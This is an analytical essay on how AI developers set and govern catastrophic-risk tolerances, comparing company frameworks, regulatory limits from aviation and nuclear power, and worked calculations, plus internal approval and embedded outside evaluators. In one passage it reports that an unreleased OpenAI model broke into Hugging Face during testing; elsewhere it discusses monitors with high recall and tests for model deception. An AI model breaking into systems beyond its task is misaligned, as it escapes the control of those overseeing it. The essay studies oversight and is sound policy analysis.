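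The overall verdicts are also in words, and the policy has no scale for them. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers could tell that the rated risk had risen but not by how much. The change could have been from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The policy aims for the industry to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", so a "low" rating sounds like success whatever the probability. Moving from "very low" to "low" also doesn't trigger any particular step. Anthropic must give readers further analysis if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small.

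Anthropic could state what probabilities it means by "low" and "very low" risk, even without better measurements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. A similar scale from Anthropic would show readers how large the company believes a risk is, even if that belief is only an informed guess.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

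OpenAI also moved toward structured arguments in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI now thinks developers should be required to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse with the same rigour.

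OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines appear to contain no numeric acceptance limit. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese news summary, covers the technical safeguards, internal review and incident investigations, but lists no maximum probability of harm or rate of misbehaviour. According to 卜, the documentation must address alignment training, isolating the model from other systems, and live monitoring. A second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and senior leaders can each veto the training run.

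The closest thing to a limit is a rule that automatically pauses the training run if the monitoring system raises a priority alert and nobody acknowledges it within a set time. People can check afterwards whether this constraint was met, and it works without any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. But it limits only how long an alert can go unacknowledged, so a team could acknowledge every alert on time and continue a run that produced a hundred of them. The monitors are also meant to have high recall, which means catching most of the known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI could easily turn this into a numerical requirement by testing the monitors on planted examples and requiring them to catch, say, 99%.

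### The December 2025 assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found vague wording of this kind across the industry. It systematically graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gave a score, quotations, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement. Other gradings, such as Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), are broader, but this one examines in more detail what the frameworks commit each company to do.

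Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, even a qualitative one.

They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve on each criterion. The answer was 54% overall, but the result varied by subject:

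| Part of the framework | Median | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Tolerances belong in the last row. A company can copy most of what it needs for better governance from its competitors, but it will find much less to copy on how to define and measure acceptable risk.

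The other criticisms also matter for tolerances. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks nobody has listed yet, and a tolerance can't cover a risk nobody has considered. Measures against loss of control were mostly open research directions. Companies also often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which leaves it unclear what they would do if a risk exceeded the tolerance.

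These scores call for some caution. All the assessors worked at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk management framework from which they took their criteria. A company that rejects that approach would score badly. The assessors graded what the companies had written down, which can differ from what the companies do, and they checked whether commitments were present more than whether they were good. Anthropic and xAI have since replaced their frameworks, but the finding on tolerances still holds for both companies.

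### Is risk measurement too immature for a number?

The developers' main defence is that nobody can measure these risks well enough. Anthropic makes this argument about tests and safety buffers, and OpenAI about the rigour of safety cases. xAI adds that loss-of-control scenarios are speculative and that most use of AI is private, so outsiders report fewer problems than they would on a social network. Much of this is true, and a precise figure could mislead people into trusting an estimate that is mostly guesswork.

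But this argument is about estimating risk, and a tolerance is the amount of risk a company will accept. Even if a company has no idea whether its model poses a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, it can decide that it would not accept that risk. A company can still write down its tolerance when risk is poorly measured, but it will be hard to tell whether the company has kept to it. That is a reason to demand better evidence or wider safety margins.

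Developers also can't avoid having a risk tolerance, because each time they release a model they treat the remaining risk as acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that companies without an explicit tolerance define acceptable risk implicitly through their choice of safeguards. For example, in a December 2025 document, xAI relied on basic refusals against hacking but used special filters for biology and chemistry. It also concluded that its models "generally pose an acceptable risk" in nuclear and radiological matters. It gave reasons, including strict controls on nuclear materials, but never said what would have made the risk unacceptable.

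A company's past decisions can give a rough idea of its unstated tolerance. If it released one model that it thought carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and held back another at 1 in 100, its tolerance is probably between the two. The inference is loose, because the second model may have offered smaller benefits or the company may have had commercial reasons to wait. Outsiders usually can't make this inference, because companies rarely publish their risk estimates.

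Uncertainty doesn't make the implied tolerance smaller either. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to two possibilities, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million and that it is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then:

$$\tfrac12\times 0.000001+\tfrac12\times 0.01\approx 0.005$$

The risk is about 1 in 200, and almost all of it comes from the worse possibility. A developer who releases the model because the risk is "too uncertain to quantify" is accepting that risk.

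The defence is much stronger for indicators. Any fixed score on a particular benchmark will go out of date, and MASK was a poor proxy for catastrophic risk from the start. A company is right to want the freedom to replace such tests as models change, but it could still fix the tolerance, so that each new test has to assess risk against the same limit.

Fines may be another reason for vague wording. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Publishing a number makes a violation easier to prove, so any rule that penalizes companies only for breaking their own commitments will tend to discourage precise commitments. Nothing in xAI's framework shows that the company dropped its limits for this reason.

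A usable tolerance could fit in two sentences: "We will not deploy a model if we judge that it adds more than a 1 in *X* chance per year of an event that kills more than *N* people. If our estimates give a range, the upper end counts." The second sentence is needed because the risk is hard to measure. A developer that knows little about the risk will have a wide range, and will have to gather evidence, add safeguards or limit access until the upper end falls below the limit. Some developers would find that no useful model passes at the *X* they first had in mind. They would then have to publicly accept a higher risk and explain why, or hold the model back.

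## Justifying a tolerance with numbers

A company that promises to accept "no more than a 1 in *X* chance per year" of a catastrophe has to choose *X* and defend the choice. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and dangerous cargo have done this for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed their practice and found no good general guidance on how to pick a level. Most regulators seem to have copied numbers from other industries or countries. Those that worked out their own relied on both accident records and convention.

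### How other industries set their numbers

| Rule | Regulator | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | US Federal Aviation Administration, 1988 | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each kind of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing |
| US nuclear safety goal | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1983 | 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents | People living within a mile of a plant |
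| British nuclear limits | Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2020 | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public |
| Dutch nuclear curve | Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, 2020 | 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in a billion for 1,000 | Accidents that kill groups of people |

European certification guidance explains where the aviation number comes from. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The engineers wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them:

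$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

Accident records support a total of about 1 in 10 million per hour. The 1 in a billion standard comes from dividing that total by an assumed figure of one hundred, which the guidance describes as arbitrary. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, attributes the standard to expert consensus, which seems fair.

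People who borrow the number for AI often treat it as a limit for the whole aircraft. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the SaferAI proposal on which Stelling and colleagues based their grading of company frameworks, converts it to one catastrophe per 114,155 years of flying. That is correct for a single kind of failure. For all hundred kinds together, the limit is one per 1,140 years, not counting crashes from pilot error.

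The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on risks that Americans already faced. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 of them a year, so a plant could add up to 0.1% of that, or 5 in 10 million, to a neighbour's risk of an early death. A second goal applied the same percentage to cancer deaths among people within 50 miles. The commission consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal. It uses the goals to decide whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

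Britain has two limits on risk and a test for anything between them. The Health and Safety Executive looked at everyday risks such as driving when it considered how much nuclear risk people would tolerate. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a new valve costs £3 million and would save one life that officials value at £2 million. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the valve, but the British test would probably require it. Critics call the test vague because nobody has fixed how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. But it does press operators who have already met the upper limit to keep reducing risk. Constrained training lacks this pressure, because the penalty fades to zero once the model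 is within its limit.

The Dutch rule belongs to a family known as F–N curves, which plot the permitted frequency of accidents against the number of deaths. For an accident that kills $n$ people, the permitted yearly probability is:

$$P(n)=\frac{10^{-3}}{n^2}$$

An accident that kills 1,000 people is 100 times as deadly as one that kills 10, but its permitted probability is 10,000 times smaller. Expected deaths therefore fall from one every 10,000 years to one every million years. The square in that formula reflects the view that losing 1,000 people at once is worse than losing ten people on a hundred occasions, and no accident record can justify it.

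Regulators set very different limits on the probability of large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite two rules that cover events killing 1,000 people. A British rule on transporting dangerous substances treats a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, while a Swiss rule on fixed installations and tunnels sets that threshold at 1 in a billion. Some of this hundred-thousandfold difference comes from the different activities the rules cover. Still, a developer who says that its tolerance matches "other industries" could mean a limit anywhere in a very wide range.

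### Grounds for accepting a risk

One way to justify a number is to look at the risks people already accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr did this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), comparing the death rates of activities such as driving and flying with their benefits. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He also concluded that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so a technology with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

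People can put up with a risk without agreeing to it. Many drivers don't know their chance of dying, and many have no other way to get to work. Starr's distinction between voluntary and imposed risks also counts against a lenient tolerance for AI. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start may never have used a chatbot, so the stricter standard for imposed risks should apply.

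Asking people directly which risks they accept avoids having to guess from their behaviour. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues did this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), where people in Oregon rated thirty activities and technologies. The respondents wanted many of these to be safer, which undermines the idea that the public consents to existing risks. But stated preferences are unstable. People often offer similar amounts of money to remove two risks when one is ten times the other. Their answers also depend on the wording, so a developer that ran its own survey could pick the wording that suited it.

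Cost-benefit analysis sets the tolerance where the benefits of an activity outweigh its expected harm. Shipping regulators are among the few who have done this systematically. They took aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, calculated its benefit per death, and applied that ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which Koessler and colleagues point out would work badly for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific advance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that the method works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that are hard to price. It also leaves out fairness, since one group may get the benefits while another bears the risk.

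The calculation fails for the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI developers argue for safety, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, so no benefit could justify any release. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to assign extinction a finite severity or limit its probability separately. The Dutch curve doesn't help much, because at a million deaths it permits a yearly probability of 1 in a million billion, which no developer could demonstrate.

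The last way to justify a tolerance is to compare it with natural or existing risk, as the American safety goals do. In the 1980s, Dutch officials started from the death rate of children aged 10 to 14, which was the lowest of any age group at about 1 in 10,000 a year, and let a hazardous site add 1% to it. That addition is 1 in a million a year, a figure many regulators now use for the risk to an individual. European transport has a looser version, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

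However, a hundred hazards that each met the Dutch limit would together double the child's risk of dying. A limit set by comparison with existing risks also loosens as those risks grow. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) found this weakness in Anthropic's first policy, which tentatively placed its highest threshold where AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. If the risk from other sources rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before the threshold applied.

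For AI, comparison with existing risk is the most useful of these grounds, as long as it uses a fixed past level of risk and the developer shares the allowance with everyone else who adds to the risk. The comparison can show that a proposed number is far too high, but it doesn't produce a unique number.

### Numbers proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company decide how much risk it accepts, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then base its decisions mostly on those capabilities, which it can measure more reliably than risk. They don't recommend a specific level. The main advantage of this procedure is that the company commits itself before it has a finished model to sell. Using a common unit such as expected deaths also shows whether a company is stricter about hacking than about biology for no good reason.

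Anderson-Samways and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave numbers, drawing on a survey of tolerances for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the level of harm that Anthropic then called catastrophic. The highest permitted frequencies ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year, which Britain adopted in 1991 and later tightened tenfold, to 1 in 10 billion for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic. The researchers tentatively suggested that Anthropic place its top safety level within this range and the level below it a hundred times lower.

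These numbers apply to the risk before safeguards, so they determine when a company must add them. Even so, they are much stricter than Anthropic's first policy. The researchers cite an estimate that the chance of people causing a biological disaster of this size without AI is above 1% a year. An AI threshold equal to that baseline would be at least a hundred times higher than the most lenient industrial limit in the survey.

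*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* explicitly treats the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different dangers. For the near term, it suggests pairing a probability with a described event, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model lets someone damage critical infrastructure. That damage could be a brief local power cut or the loss of a national grid, and a 10% chance of the second would be much worse. Another example links a model's capability, the developer's security and the tolerated risk, so that fixing any two determines the third. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must reach a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If it can't reach that level, it has to stop development until it can.

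*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of harm, including discrimination and mass unemployment, but states nearly all its thresholds in words. A model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it is "substantially more useful" than the internet, textbooks and manuals. Where the paper illustrates a numerical threshold, it leaves the percentages as *x* and *y*. It is more specific about caution, and suggests a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take such a model back.

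By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) had compared the extra damage that an AI model would add to cybercrime with a benchmark of $1 billion a year. The figure comes from California's law on frontier AI, which uses it to define a catastrophe from a single incident. It doesn't mean that Californians accept $1 billion of expected damage every year, and the paper uses it only as a rough reference. The example in the SaferAI proposal, a 1% chance of losing $500 million, is an expected loss of $5 million, so the benchmark is 200 times as lenient. Neither figure was meant to be final, but a gap that large shows how little agreement there is.

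### From a yearly tolerance to a training limit

These proposals apply to harm in the world, while a training program needs a rate of harmful responses. An invented example connects them. Suppose a developer tolerates $T=10^{-4}$ catastrophes a year from misuse of its model, or one in 10,000 years. It expects $M$ = 1 million malicious requests a year, and each request that the model assists has a chance $q=10^{-8}$ of leading to a catastrophe. If the model assists a share $s$ of the requests, then:

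$$M\,s\,q\le T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le\frac{T}{Mq}=\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{6}\times 10^{-8}}=1\%$$

The developer can estimate the number of requests from its logs and measure the share in tests. Nobody can measure $q$, and the answer depends on it completely:

| Chance of catastrophe per assisted request | Largest share the model may assist |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% |
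| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |

The worst possibility again dominates the average. If the three values are equally likely, the average chance is $3.7\times10^{-8}$ and the permitted share is about 0.27%. A developer who chose the middle row as a compromise and allowed 1% would exceed the tolerance almost fourfold on average.

The permitted share also applies to the whole system, including any filters. If a separate filter catches 90% of the harmful answers, the model could assist 10% of malicious requests, the limit in Han's experiment, and only 1% would get through. With the filter off, as Anthropic's were for its contractors' chats, 10% would get through, ten times the permitted share. If malicious requests double, the permitted share halves, even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone who sets a training limit this way therefore needs a forecast of how people will use the model and a plan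 in case the forecast is wrong.

Repeated attempts can break the calculation. Suppose the million requests come from a million different people, and each of them will try up to 100 times. If the model assists 1% of attempts at random, 63% of these people eventually get help:

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Even if everyone stops at their first success, the expected number of catastrophes is 63 times the tolerance. To keep the share of people who get help at 1%, the developer would need a limit of about 0.01% per attempt. The developer could also block accounts after a few refusals, which might be easier than training a model to be a hundred times more reliable.

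The single value of $q$ is an average over requests with very different risks. Suppose one request in a hundred carries a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe and the rest carry almost none. The average is still 1 in 100 million. A model that assisted only the dangerous requests would meet the 1% limit but produce a hundred times the tolerated risk. A model that refused those requests and assisted all the others would cause almost no catastrophic risk but far exceed the limit. Separate limits for each kind of request would largely fix this, but the developer would need a separate estimate of $q$ for each.

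Part of the tolerance also has to cover dangers that don't start with a malicious request, such as sabotage by the model or theft of it. If these dangers take up half of the yearly tolerance, the permitted share in the example falls from 1% to 0.5%. American rules for rocket launches once divided the tolerance by type of danger, allowing about 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. These limits were later replaced with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A single limit lets the operator choose where to take the risk. Separate limits are easier to check, but someone has to make sure that they add up to an acceptable total. The same problem arises between companies, since five developers, each with a yearly tolerance of 1 in 10,000, could together cause a catastrophe every 2,000 years on average.

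The length of the period matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month period fits the business calendar but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Anterola and colleagues made the closest published calculation to this one. For each type of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Open access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion. To bring this down to $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the open level:

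$$\frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{\$67.9\text{ billion}}\approx 1.5\%$$

The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added damage scales with this estimate, so the permitted access ranges from about 7% at the low end of the interval to 0.7% at the high end. Most of the other inputs, including the effect of each kind of access restriction, are the researchers' own assumptions, and they call the result illustrative. Identity checks, monitoring and refusals would all contribute to the reduction, so the result isn't a limit on a model's answers, and only an audit could show whether these measures had achieved it.

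### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics say such calculations make guesses look like measurements, and a good deal of evidence supports this criticism. There are few AI incidents to learn from, and none of the kind that would matter most. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimate it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility".

Biological weapons are the hardest case. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If one of the physical stages has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however much a chatbot helps with planning. But an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the stage has a 27% chance, and a risk model that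 includes only one route would understate the risk almost threefold. The researchers found too little evidence to fill in such a model and gave no overall number for biology.

Asking experts for estimates only partly fills the gap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine specialists gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They differed far more about quantities, such as how many attackers AI would attract, than about probabilities of success. For the other eight, the researchers had language models play the role of experts. In the comparison with the human specialists, the language models tended to predict less added risk and expressed less uncertainty, both of which would make an AI system look safer to release. The researchers advise against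 using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

They answer the charge of false precision by arguing that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numbers also make predictions easier to test. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase losses is much harder to refute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" point to a real concern but can't support consistent enforcement.

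Using ranges instead of single figures partly addresses this criticism. In the method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe, each expert gives a most likely value and an interval around it. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from these estimates and reports the spread of results. This spread represents uncertainty better than a single figure does, but it can still be too narrow. It includes only the scenarios someone thought of, and the cybersecurity specialists varied greatly in how confident they were that they could judge their own uncertainty.

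A safety margin gives some protection against that. Raman and colleagues give one option, comparing the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold, which in the invented example means using the 0.1% limit. The size of a margin is still a judgement, since nobody knows how far outside the interval the true value might be.

With measurable indicators, people can argue about a test score instead of a probability that no one can observe. Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards start once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. They chose this boundary partly because a specific success rate, such as 5%, would be harder to defend. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the matter. However, the condition doesn't prevent this, because a single success always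 meets it with the type of interval they use. No model had completed the attack before 2026, but in April GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10 according to the later of two reports.

Their indicator doesn't depend on the dollar calculation, so it avoids the dispute about false precision but can't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Indicators also become less useful as models improve. The SaferAI proposal used a 60% score on Cybench as its example in February 2025, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had excluded that test because models were scoring about 93%. Replacing a test requires another uncertain estimate of what the new score means, even if the tolerance stays the same.

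The charge of false precision is strongest when a developer uses an estimate to show that a model is just safe enough, and much weaker when the estimate is far above the limit. Even with the lowest figure for the cost of cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues' method gives almost $14 billion of added damage from open access, so their other assumptions would together have to overstate the damage nearly fourteenfold for the true amount to meet the $1 billion benchmark. For access restricted to vetted users, their result is below the benchmark with the central cost figure and within a factor of two of it near the top of the range. An estimate that rough can justify stronger safeguards or a delay, but not approval by itself.

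## Approving the limit inside a company

When estimates of catastrophic risk are this rough, whether a model is released depends heavily on who judges them. At the leading AI companies, a small group of executives usually does. Their staff advise them, and outside evaluators can criticise the decision in public but can't change it.

### From draft to approval at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks outsiders it trusts to do the same. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

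They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after that. Anthropic created the Trust to help choose its directors, and designed it so that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a marginal risk argument (that the model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose), the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

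| Who | Ordinary risk report | Report that depends heavily on marginal risk | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house specialists | Propose | Propose | No set role |
| Other staff, trusted outsiders | Advise | Advise | No set role |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve | Approve, but need the board and Trust as well | Propose |
| Board | Informed afterwards | Must approve, so can block | Approves |
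| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed afterwards | Must approve, so can block | Advises |

The policy doesn't specify who decides whether a marginal risk argument plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people whose authority this rule limits may also decide whether it applies. Anthropic handles redactions better, because the chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version of a report leaves out too much for readers to judge it. Letting any one of them decide would also work for marginal risk arguments.

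The officer's job also includes proposing changes to the policy, approving development and deployment decisions, and receiving complaints that someone has broken the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Since the officer and the chief executive make the final decision together, either could presumably block a release by refusing to agree. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. It also doesn't bar the officer from owning shares or protect the officer from dismissal.

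Under the October 2024 version, the two executives had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Trust before moving forward. Now they must share it "promptly" after approving the report. A new model can also come out between reports. In that case the officer still has to approve the deployment, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. If the company starts using a risky model internally between reports, the next report has to discuss whether that decision was reasonable.

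The Trust can block a particular report that relies on marginal risk, but the board only has to consult it to change the standard that reports must meet. The board could therefore adopt a looser tolerance over the Trust's objections, although the Trust has some indirect influence because it helps choose directors.

As another check, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed the procedure, not whether the chief executive accepted too much risk. Such a review can catch problems like those Anthropic found in its own first review in 2024, which included a set of tests finished three days late.

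### The other four companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders from different departments. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership makes the decision and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and in September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Formally, OpenAI's directors can step in on any release, whereas Anthropic's policy requires the board's consent only in the marginal risk case.

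These arrangements may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had decided its Preparedness Framework, most of it dating from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, the dispute points to a weakness in any internal procedure, because the executives who receive a risk assessment can usually also reorganise the team that writes it.

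The other three companies have published less detail. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, internal governance bodies must find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or demand more safeguards. In 2025, xAI planned to name a "risk owner" responsible for reducing each major danger. Its 2026 framework does not specify who decides that a risk is acceptable. None of these three arrangements gives anyone outside the company a final vote.

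### Has an internal body ever stopped a release?

The clearest public case of a delay is OpenAI's August pause over Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and described the stronger safeguards it now needed. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before. It has since released a version of Astra.

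The framework clearly affected what happened, but the case provides little evidence about whether an internal body can overrule executives. Constantin attributes the pause to OpenAI as a whole, with no sign that the Safety Advisory Group or the board forced it on reluctant executives. The company had also just learned that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, which would have made carrying on as usual hard to defend. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release a model stronger than the ones it was selling, which also looks like a management decision.

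No public account seems to describe a safety committee, board or trust blocking a release that the chief executive wanted. These bodies may still influence releases early, since a team that expects a refusal will probably add safeguards or wait, and nobody outside will hear about it. But the public record would look the same if they never objected. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how often the Safety Advisory Group advises against a release and how often leadership goes ahead anyway.

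### What embedded evaluators can do

In October 2026, Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety-relevant information because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks.

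OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

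| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to an employee's | A few models, including at least one internal one, and selected safety tests | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| What the company can keep out of print | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't formally confirm |
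| What the evaluator can still disclose | That redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations limit the conclusions |

None of these terms gives an evaluator a vote on a release or on the risk tolerance. Evaluators come closest to formal influence at OpenAI, where Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. The committee, which can delay a release, will therefore see evidence that management didn't select or edit. Transluce will also examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. This is useful for anyone who has to judge a limit, because a low measured rate means very little if the tests miss most deception.

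Redaction is already a serious problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

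One of Anthropic's own limits, its threshold for automated research, depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

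A speed-up of 2 wouldn't automatically cross the threshold, which has other conditions, including that progress is likely to keep accelerating. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and its decision affects how much outside scrutiny it must accept. Its policy requires a formal external review only if a model has crossed this threshold and the public report is heavily redacted, or if the Trust asks for one. Without METR's access, the public would have known only that Anthropic put the speed-up below 2.

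Formal reviews also tend to come late. Under the policy, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within another 30 days. Ordinarily, the executives have already approved the report by then, so the comments can arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey was too small and coarse. The review was useful, but the release had already happened.

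OpenAI's programme has drawn sharper criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company has accepted too much risk, because the public might not learn of it until after the release.

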